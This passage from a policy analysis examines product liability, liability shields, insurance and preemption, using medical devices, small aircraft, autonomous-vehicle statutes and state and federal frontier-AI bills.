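| High to moderate risk (12 device types) | 510(k) replaced full approval | Little change | No consistent change, but the preferred estimate shows more hospitalizations |
| Moderate to low risk, 1996 and 1998 | 510(k) review ended | Rose | Hospitalizations were 61 to 71 percent lower than expected without the change |
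| Moderate to low risk, 2015 (more than 200 device types) | 510(k) review ended | Little change | No significant change |

The bottom two rows are the best evidence for liability. The FDA removed the same review both times, but harm fell only when the manufacturers also became easier to sue. Harm also fell more among companies with more assets, which have more to lose in court. Small companies can escape part of a large judgment through bankruptcy, and bankruptcies became more common in lawsuits against small device makers after the change.

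Two problems weaken this conclusion. The 1996 change came in the same year that manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's main database of device problems, and Rogers accepts that this probably exaggerates the immediate fall. Reports from other sources, such as hospitals, also fell, which suggests that the improvement was at least partly real. The second problem is that *Lohr* had already weakened the defence in 1996 for devices still in the moderate-risk class, so a product that left the class in 1998 may have had less protection to lose than Rogers's explanation requires.

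Rogers also estimated that moving a device from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class made it safer only if that type of device had existed for about 30 years. For moves from moderate to low risk, the figure was 63 years. Engineers usually know how such old products fail, so a manufacturer that wants to avoid lawsuits knows what to fix. Developers of new AI systems are still discovering how those systems fail, so the estimates give little support for relying on liability alone for them.

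All three studies indicate that device companies respond to the threat of lawsuits, and two of them link more liability to safer products. None of them establishes whether patients with fully approved devices suffered more injuries because of *Riegel*. Rogers studied companies that lost protection, and companies that gain it may not do exactly the opposite. For example, a manufacturer that has built a good testing laboratory may keep using it after a court grants immunity, at least for a while.

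### Small aircraft and the care that pilots take

A study of small aircraft suggests the opposite. Annual American production of these planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits, many of them over planes that were decades old. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally bars suits against the manufacturer once a small plane is 18 years old. Cessna then resumed making piston-engined planes.

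Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok examined the law's effect on safety in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). Because the manufacturer's liability for a plane ends when the plane reaches a set age, they could look for a change in accidents at that age. The probability of an accident fell when the exemption began. They also found direct evidence that pilots and owners had become more careful.

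Many crashes result from pilots' decisions, such as flying into bad weather or postponing maintenance. Suppose extra maintenance costs an owner $2,000 a year and prevents $4,000 of expected harm. An owner who bears all of the harm will pay for the maintenance. An owner who expects to recover 60 percent of any loss by suing the manufacturer will skip it, because it saves that owner only $1,600. Taking away the right to sue makes the maintenance worthwhile again.

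The manufacturer had little room to become less careful, because it had designed and built the exempted planes at least 18 years earlier, when it still expected to pay for their accidents, and it remains liable for a new plane during its first 18 years. Congress also preserved several kinds of claim. People on the ground can still sue if an old plane hits them, and so can anyone whose injury resulted from a danger that the manufacturer knowingly concealed from the aviation regulator.

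A liability shield is therefore least harmful when the victims can do a lot to prevent the accident and the firm has already made its important decisions. Some users of AI are rather like pilots in this respect. A programmer who lets an AI agent manage a company's servers can limit its permissions and keep backups. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has no such control, and neither does someone who falls ill because a stranger used an AI model to help make a biological weapon.

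### The Illinois bill

Illinois considered protecting frontier AI developers from liability for catastrophes, which victims can do little to prevent. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, the protection in bill SB 3444 would have applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill expressly included cases in which an AI model helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

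To qualify for immunity, a developer had to meet two main conditions. It had to publish a safety plan, and it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (by consciously ignoring a serious risk). The bill provided no way to enforce the plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said a company's state of mind does not usually matter when the law deals with highly dangerous activities. She thought it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally.

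The recklessness condition could also have discouraged testing. A developer that tested its model, found that it could help make a nerve agent and released it anyway might well have lost the protection, while one that never ran the test could more easily say that it had not known. Requiring specific tests, or treating a failure to test as recklessness, would have reduced this problem.

The thresholds would have given developers that met the bill's conditions more financial reason to prevent some smaller accidents than larger ones. Suppose one precaution would cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, and another would do the same for a $5 billion accident. The first prevents $5 million of expected harm and the second prevents $50 million, but the developer would have saved up to $5 million in expected damages by taking the first and nothing by taking the second. It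 would also have owed nothing for an accident that caused $1.1 billion of property damage, but could have owed the full amount for one that caused $900 million.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would receive so much protection for doing so little.

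Anthropic instead backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would have created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Both companies wanted the state to require published safety plans, but they disagreed over what a developer should get in return for publishing one.

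In May, OpenAI disavowed the liability shield. That month the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside safety audits. Both companies had endorsed it, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. OpenAI's change of position suggests that a shield for disasters is hard to defend in public. It also shows that a company may accept new duties without getting immunity in return, so legislators should be slow to assume that a company will cooperate only if it gets immunity.

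### Harm done by other people

In March 2026, the White House proposed protecting AI developers from liability when other people misuse their models. Unlike the protection in the Illinois bill, this would depend on who did the harm rather than how large it was.

Immunity rests on a reasonable principle. Courts do not normally hold a knife maker responsible for a stabbing, and a developer cannot foresee everything that millions of users will try. A developer liable for every misuse might withdraw useful features, as DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling their materials to implant makers. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has even less control over how people use it.

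However, the developer is often the only party that can both prevent misuse and afford to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose fraudsters use an AI model to steal $10 million a year, and a filter costing $1 million would halve the losses. The fraudsters will not buy the filter, and the victims do not know which model the fraudsters used. If only the fraudsters are liable, nobody has a reason to buy the filter, but the developer does if courts can hold it liable for leaving out a sensible precaution.

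American gun law shows why exceptions to immunity matter. A 2005 statute protects gun makers and dealers from most suits over crimes others commit with their products, but it allows claims against a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington over its marketing, and the company's insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022. A law shielding AI developers from suits over misuse could allow similar claims against a developer that skipped standard safeguards or ignored repeated reports of abuse. Without such exceptions, a developer would have no legal incentive to monitor its users.

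By contrast, a Democratic draft from October 2026 would make it easier to sue over harm from AI. How much such a law would improve safety depends on how often victims can already recover damages. In the earlier example of a product whose risk turns out to be severe, a firm that expects to pay for 5 percent of the harm it causes takes no care, while one that expects to pay for 30 percent takes high care. Easier lawsuits could therefore improve safety considerably where victims struggle to obtain evidence. They would help less where firms already expect to pay for most of the harm, and might mainly add legal costs.

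### Whether liability can prevent a catastrophe

Even without a shield, a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets, and one of its models has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution costing $200 million would halve that chance. It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million. Because that is less than the precaution costs, the developer has no financial reason to take it.

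The problem is smaller for the technology companies that are worth far more than $50 billion. But investors would sell shares in such a company after a disaster, and courts would have much less to distribute than its market value the day before.

Victims would also have to prove what caused the disaster. If a terrorist group released a virus after asking an AI model for advice, victims might have to show that the group could not have succeeded by using textbooks or a rival company's model. The developer may have the only record of the conversations, or no record at all if the group ran the model on its own computers. The worst disasters could also leave nobody able to sue. Lawsuits in Galasso and Luo's study typically lasted seven years, and at that pace any lessons would come long after the developer had replaced the model.

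Weil proposes a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a certain fault causes 1,000 minor accidents for every disaster, and each disaster costs $100 billion more than the developer could pay. Adding $100 million to the damages for each minor accident would make the developer pay the missing $100 billion, on average, before the disaster happened. But judges have little evidence for estimating the ratio of minor accidents to disasters, and a court that thought it was 10,000 to one would add only $10 million. The method also fails if no smaller accidents come before a catastrophe.

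So liability is a weak protection against catastrophes, but that is a poor reason to remove it. In the example, the developer would still pay up to $50 million for a precaution that halved the risk. If it were completely immune from lawsuits, it would pay nothing unless it cared about its reputation or the victims. The limits of liability are a better reason to add safety requirements that apply before a disaster, and Shavell's work on combining the two supports this.

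### Insurers as regulators

Governments can make liability more effective by requiring firms to carry insurance. An insurer that must pay for accidents can inspect a company, charge it more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover it. Rogers suggests requiring insurance for device companies below a certain size, which can otherwise use bankruptcy to avoid paying large damages. The insurer could insist on maintenance, incident reports and participation in recalls.

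The Texas oil industry offers some evidence that this can work. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that when Texas required producers to guarantee money for environmental damage, some small companies left the industry and environmental outcomes improved. The companies that left tended to have poor records. But regulators and insurers don't understand frontier AI as well as they understood oil wells, and the damage it could do isn't limited like that from a badly sealed well.

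Nuclear power is a closer comparison for very large losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant buys private insurance, and all the operators must contribute if an accident costs more than that plant's policy covers. In return, the law caps the operators' liability at the total these two layers provide, about $16 billion. Each operator has a reason to worry about the others' safety, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

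Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, drew on this precedent in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) to propose that frontier developers be strictly liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic accidents and be required to insure against them. Insurers would have a reason to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. Trout thought this would pay for research that regulators could use, but did not expect it to replace regulation.

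The main obstacle is that insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. An insurer may respond by charging every developer the same high price, which gives none of them a reason to be safer than the rest. It may also compete for customers by asking few questions, much like a lenient private verifier. And because an insurer can go bankrupt too, it may ignore losses larger than its capital. Regulators would have to check that insurers held enough money and based their prices on real tests of the models. Insurance also depends on developers being liable for harm. If Illinois had passed SB 3444, developers that met its conditions would have had no reason to insure against the disasters it covered, and insurers would have had no reason to inspect them for those dangers.

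## Autonomous vehicle statutes

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in 2011, after Google lobbied for it. Google's sister company Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, in Arizona. Companies wanted statutes so early because traffic law assumed that every car had a human driver, and nobody could be sure how a court would treat a car without one.

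Before 2017, Texas law defined an operator broadly enough to include a company, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *What is the Legal Framework for Automated Vehicles in Texas?* But every operator needed a licence, and applicants had to supply fingerprints, a photograph and a date of birth. Operators also had to stop the engine and remove the key before leaving a vehicle unattended, and had to help anyone injured in a crash.

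Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued in 2012 that automated vehicles were probably legal in the United States because no law clearly prohibited them. That gave little assurance to a company about to spend billions of dollars, so the industry had a fair case for clear rules. Legislatures can make some of these clarifications without reducing safety, such as exempting software from fingerprinting requirements.

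Other old rules protected people, and software had to be programmed to follow them. For example, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children off. The Institute noted that no public demonstration had shown that an automated vehicle could obey such rules. In 2025 Austin's school district recorded Waymo cars repeatedly passing stopped school buses, and that December Waymo recalled its software.

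### What the early laws settled

Nevada's legislature left most decisions to its motor vehicle department, which had to write rules on safety, insurance and testing before autonomous vehicles could operate. Michigan in 2016 and Texas in 2017 wrote more of the rules into their statutes.

| | Nevada 2011 | Michigan 2016 | Texas 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Under rules written by the motor vehicle department | Yes, including cars with no human inside | Yes, with no permit |
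| Who counts as the driver | Under the 2012 regulations, whoever engages the system | The automated system, for traffic law | The owner of the system, for traffic law |
| Insurance | Left to regulations; from 2013, $5 million for testing | Ordinary cover, with $10 million for technology companies that want to qualify as manufacturers | The same as for any car |
| Local rules | Not addressed | Barred for on-demand networks of automated vehicles | Barred |

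Texas required teenage drivers, but not automated driving systems, to pass a driving test. The vehicle had to be able to obey traffic law, meet federal safety standards and carry a device to record crashes, but the Texas A&M Transportation Institute found no licensing or registration requirement that would verify what the system could do. Federal standards did not verify this either, because they covered equipment such as brakes and steering wheels, not driving skill.

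The insurance rules were also weak. Texas requires only $30,000 of cover per injured person. The low minimum matters mainly for small operators, since Waymo's parent company can pay large claims. If a company with $1 million in assets and the minimum policy causes $3 million of injuries to one person, almost $2 million will go unpaid. As in Shavell's model, the company also has too little reason to prevent the crash.

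Barring local rules gave firms uniform rules within the state. A taxi that crosses a dozen suburbs in a day would have trouble following different rules in each. But cities run the fire engines and traffic signals that driverless cars sometimes obstruct, so they may notice problems before the state does. The ban also left some legal uncertainty, because Texas already let cities keep small electric vehicles off some streets for safety reasons. The Institute could not say which law would apply if such a vehicle drove itself.

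Texas kept its light regime for almost nine years, a long time for such a young technology, before tightening it. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially, and lets the state suspend or withdraw that authorisation. The requirement took effect in May 2026. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March and that another had driven into floodwater in April.

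### Michigan's manufacturers

Kirk Steudle, the director of Michigan's transport department, told Korosec that General Motors and other carmakers developed the state's self-driving car bills and presented them to his department and to the senator who introduced them (*Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country*, 2016). One bill, SB 996, allowed only "motor vehicle manufacturers" to run networks of self-driving taxis, which it called SAVE projects. Uber, which was testing self-driving taxis at the time but did not make cars, objected to the bill's "anti-tech protectionist elements" and warned other states not to copy it.

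Lawmakers responded by widening the definition in a companion bill, SB 995. A technology company could qualify if it had built automated vehicles that met federal standards, driven them a million miles on public roads with a test driver, and obtained $10 million in insurance. Korosec reports that Uber welcomed these changes but still opposed SB 996. Steudle said Google and Uber were now comfortable that they could qualify.

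GM defended the restriction on safety grounds. This argument has some merit, because a carmaker answers to federal regulators for the whole vehicle and must recall it if it is defective. But the law did not require traditional carmakers to have driven a million automated miles, as it should have if that mileage was evidence of safety. A start-up with five test cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would have needed four years to reach that total, while a carmaker with no experience of automated driving could have started at once.

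The same law required a manufacturer running a SAVE project to assume liability for crashes in which the automated system was at fault. This duty is valuable, and Michigan could have opened the market to any company willing to accept it and able to pay damages.

Carmakers also did not get especially clear rules from a law they had helped to write. Smith told Korosec that the final laws were "still a mess". He pointed out that this law's definitions of "driver" and "operator" could include the taxi company, the engineer who starts the car, the passenger and the automated system itself.

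### When the system is the driver

Michigan's law treats an engaged automated system as the driver for purposes of traffic-law compliance. Several other states have similar provisions, often called deemed-driver clauses. These clauses prevent a passenger asleep in the back of a robotaxi from being treated as a negligent driver, and they let a rule that requires the driver to signal apply to software.

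Software can't pay a fine or compensate anyone. California police have stopped driverless cars for traffic violations and had nobody to ticket. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets them send a notice to the manufacturer instead. Texas avoids part of the problem by naming the driving system's owner as the operator, but only for traffic law. It may also be unclear who owns the system in a privately owned car, since buyers usually license the software rather than own it.

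William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, have criticised these clauses for leaving a gap in civil liability. If a human driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue for negligence by showing that a reasonable driver would have stopped. If software is driving, nobody in the car has broken a duty of care, so the cyclist may have to sue the manufacturer for a defective product. That can mean hiring experts to examine the code and propose a safer design.

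Suppose the cyclist has lost $80,000, an ordinary negligence case costs $20,000 to bring, and a case about defective software costs $250,000. The cyclist would bring the first case but not the second. The manufacturer would then pay only for the worst crashes, and it would save little by fixing faults that mostly cause moderate injuries. A deemed-driver clause can therefore partly shield the manufacturer from liability, even if its drafters only wanted to update the traffic code.

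Widen and Koopman propose that a computer driver should owe the same duty of care as a human driver, and that the manufacturer should be liable for any breach. Courts already know how to decide whether a driver should have stopped, so they could decide most cases without looking at the code.

The main objection is that an automated fleet may be much safer than human drivers overall and still make some mistakes that no careful human would make. Making its manufacturer pay for each one could slow a technology that saves lives. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, puts this more bluntly, calling the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. But human drivers with excellent records also pay when they run a red light. A fleet that causes 80 percent fewer injuries should face far fewer claims, so under equal rules it would have lower liability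 costs than the drivers it replaces. The proposal would be unfair only if juries held software to a much higher standard than people.

### Britain's responsible company

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the government authorises the vehicle to drive itself. This company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must be of good repute and able to meet its obligations. It can be fined or lose its authorisation if the vehicle does not meet the required standard. Withholding safety information from the government or giving false information can be a crime.

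In Britain, a person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when the system issues a proper request. This immunity should do little harm to safety, because it protects someone who cannot control the car and leaves the company responsible. For injuries, an earlier law from 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim first, so an injured cyclist does not need a software expert to claim compensation. The insurer then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

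Under the Act, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose drivers cause an average of four injuries per million miles, and careful, competent drivers cause two and a half. A system that causes three would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the Act's standard.

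Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible and roughly how safe the vehicles must be. Parliament left the details to a statement of safety principles and later regulations, which lets ministers revise the tests as they learn more, but firms have had to wait for those details. In June 2025 the government announced that companies could begin small commercial pilots in spring 2026 and that the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027, more than three years after Parliament passed it. Britain has less experience with driverless cars as a result, and the new system has yet to deal with a serious crash.

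### Arizona and California

Arizona had very few rules when Uber moved test cars there in December 2016. California had just revoked their registrations because Uber refused to apply for a testing permit. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe.

Federal investigators found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and Uber had recently cut the staff in each car from two to one. The investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention but listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing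 causes.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. California's stricter rules might not have prevented the death, since the state's permit did not involve a technical test of the software. But they would have required Uber to train its test drivers and report its crashes.

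In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened.

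California's permit system had not prevented the crash, but it gave the state a powerful way to respond. Cruise paid $1.5 million to federal regulators and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over its reporting, small sums compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the business. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and within days it halted driverless operations nationwide. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Texas, where Cruise had also been carrying passengers, had no permit to suspend at the time, so people in Houston and Austin probably benefited from California's rules.

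Steudle dismissed California's system in 2016 because it published data that only an expert could understand. He was partly right, since counts of how often test drivers take over from the software are a poor measure of safety. But a regulator that already requires reports is better able to notice when a company leaves something out.

### What crash data show

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports help investigators find faults, but they omit the miles each fleet has driven. A company with 100 crashes may be much safer than one with 40 if it has driven ten times as far.

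Waymo's cars drove 96 million miles without a human at the wheel up to June 2025. The company calculated that they had 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so neither study covers enough driving to compare death rates reliably.

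Independent evidence is less complete. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared crashes involving automated and human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn and dusk and twice as likely when turning. Much of the data came from earlier vehicles with a human ready to take over, so the results may not apply to Waymo's current cars.

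Injury statistics also miss some kinds of harm. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, describes Waymo cars delaying emergency crews, worsening traffic jams and driving through construction zones. If a stopped robotaxi holds up an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in any crash database.

These figures do not show whether light or strict laws make driverless cars safer. Waymo uses much the same technology in Phoenix, under light rules, and in San Francisco, under strict ones, so its record mostly reflects its own technology and practices. Companies also choose where to operate, and a careless one may prefer a state with fewer requirements, as Uber's move to Arizona suggests. Federal recalls and the threat of lawsuits apply everywhere, and a suspension in one state can stop a fleet in another. Researchers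 could compare the same companies in Texas before and after May 2026, but serious crashes are so rare that they would need years of data.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

In February 2026, Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, told a House subcommittee that Congress must "give our industry certainty" (Dingell, 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). She had worked with Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, on the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set national rules for automated vehicles and let companies sell them without steering wheels or pedals.

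The bill centers on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. For example, a company might claim that its car stops for pedestrians who step out from between parked vans. It would explain how the sensors and software do this, and support the claim with track tests, simulations and road records. This approach suits a changing technology because the company has to justify its design, but lawmakers do not have to decide in advance which sensors or tests are best.

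The value of a safety case depends on who checks it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases, and a platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its case. The January draft of the American bill, the House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would have required a manufacturer to complete a safety case before selling a vehicle but to show it to the government only on request. The manufacturer would also have set its own criteria for acceptable performance.

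The draft required a company to describe the hardware, the conditions in which the system can drive, how it is tested and its ability to handle hazards such as school buses and emergency vehicles. The company could choose whether to describe how it manages safety, checks software updates, monitors cars on the road and learns from incidents. These descriptions should also have been required, because Uber's failures in Arizona were largely failures of safety management, and many faults in driverless cars appear only after the cars are in use.

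The draft's definitions of automation could also have gone out of date, because they came from the April 2021 edition of an engineering society's document. If the society revised the document, the transport secretary would have had 120 days to decide whether to adopt the changes. If the secretary refused, the old definitions would have stayed in force. The secretary would also have had to issue a final rule on safety cases by September 2027, but missing the deadline would only have required the secretary to explain the delay to Congress.

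On the other hand, the draft would have created a national crash database covering any crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, police filed a report, or a vehicle needed towing. It would have counted a crash if the system had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company could not avoid reporting by handing control back to a human just before impact. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), a staff memo, also lists crash reporting and safety cases among the main provisions of the bill as introduced.

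### Displacing state law

The sharpest disagreement was over states' power to regulate. According to an analysis by the lawyer Adam Raviv, cited in Smart Cities Dive (2026), the draft would stop state and local governments from regulating a vehicle whose safety case is on file with NHTSA, though it might allow rules for vehicles already in use. Manufacturers could certify their own safety cases.

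Under existing vehicle law, a state generally loses the power to set its own standard only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. Under the draft, a state could lose that power because the manufacturer had written a document, even though no regulator had approved it.

The industry has good reasons to want one national standard. A car that is allowed to drive itself in Nevada but not in California is much less useful, and building different versions for different states costs money without necessarily making anyone safer. Delay can also lead to deaths. *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Schakowsky, 2026) states that almost 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated vehicles took over 1 percent of driving and cut deaths by 80 percent, they would save about 320 lives a year. This supports getting safe vehicles on the road quickly, but it does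 not justify waiving the requirement for evidence that they are safe, since a bad system would add to the deaths.

Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the bill and that unions resisted it. At a hearing in January, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the safety case provisions "problematic" because companies would not have to submit their cases routinely. The Center for Auto Safety's written testimony (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the broad claim of federal authority. After a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars blocking traffic, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more data on cars that stop unexpectedly.

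The subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to advance the bill. Dingell, who had withdrawn her sponsorship, voted no but told colleagues she still expected a bipartisan law, Smart Cities Dive reports. The bill was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

NHTSA can already set performance standards for vehicles without waiting for Congress. In July 2026, the Trump administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Federal rules would give companies uniformity, but only on the issues they cover.

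### Automated trucks

Legislation on automated trucks did better in Congress. In May 2026, the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion transport bill with a section on automated trucks and buses. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national safety standard (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Manufacturers would have to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one.

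The bill also contains duties that the SELF DRIVE draft lacked. A human operator would have to be on board when a vehicle carries mainly children or certain hazardous materials. Remote drivers would have to hold commercial licences, work from inside the United States and stay within the usual limits on driving hours. A committee including unions, police, insurers and safety advocates would recommend further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker may supervise. The bill would also extend existing federal preemption of state truck safety rules to automated trucks.

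Most of the 62 members were probably voting for roads and bridges, so the margin does not prove the truck provisions were popular. But the bill sets a benchmark and gives several of the industry's critics a formal role, which may have made its preemption clause easier to accept.

The full House has not debated or voted on the bill. In November, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that it was unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Lawmakers had already extended the existing transport law to 11 December (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). Government funding runs out on the same day, and Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another temporary extension was the most likely outcome.

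Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will expire unless Congress passes them before the new session begins in January. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the House transport committee, wants to use H.R. 8870 as the starting point for negotiations in 2027. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states are writing their own rules for automated trucks amid public opposition and lawsuits.

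## One national rulebook for frontier AI

A frontier developer has a stronger case for uniform rules than most businesses because it trains one model and offers it everywhere, so its safety testing has to satisfy the strictest state. A restaurant chain, by contrast, can follow fifty different hygiene codes because each kitchen is in one state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes members of both parties in favor of uniform rules. Obernolte, a California Republican, wants "clear rules of the road" for developers, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wants to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork".

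Congress could set a floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than federal law does. Only a ceiling gives firms full uniformity, and Congress could impose one even without setting any federal requirements.

### What a ceiling removes

The usual argument for floors is that states can try different rules and compare the results. Such comparisons work less well for frontier AI than for hiring software. If Illinois requires developers to do more testing, people in Texas use the same safer model, so Texas can't serve as a comparison.

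A stricter state can still uncover problems. If an auditor working under Illinois law found that a developer had skipped half the tests it promised to run, the audit would show that making developers publish their promises, as California does, was not enough. No state could have ordered that audit under a federal ceiling with no audit requirement.

A ceiling also leaves Congress as the only legislature that can tighten a weak rule. In the two-period example, a weak rule that survives when the risk is severe adds 12 to society's loss, while a strict rule adds 2 when the risk is mild. Suppose Congress fails to tighten a weak rule 80 percent of the time, and each of three active states fails just as often. Under a ceiling, the expected extra loss when the risk is severe is 9.6. Under a floor, states can tighten the rule too, so it stays weak only if all four legislatures fail. If they act independently,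 that happens about 41 percent of the time, and the expected extra loss falls to 4.9.

States may also tighten a rule that was already right. If each of the three states has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent, and the expected loss is about 0.5. With these figures, a floor is better when the chance of severe risk is above about 10 percent. The floor's advantage shrinks if states copy each other's mistakes.

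The example also leaves out paperwork, which burdens smaller developers most. Fifty sets of state filings would also take up the time of the few people who know how to test frontier models. Conflicting duties would be worse. One state might order a developer to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret for security reasons.

### Three similar laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and so far the laws differ but don't conflict. The table draws mainly on *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

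| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Safety framework | The developer writes, publishes and follows its own | The same | The same, from 2028 |
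| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

California and Illinois define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. An AI model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Both states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

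A developer that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The extra forms may be annoying, but the deadlines don't conflict. The fines are small for companies of this size, since $3 million is 0.03 percent of $10 billion. Bad publicity probably worries developers more than the fines do.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lets the state's emergency services office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option must tell the office, and if it then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. Firms would have one reporting procedure instead of two, and California could return to its own rule if the federal one became weaker. Congress could ask other states to adopt the same clause before it considers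 a ceiling.

### "Reverse federalism"

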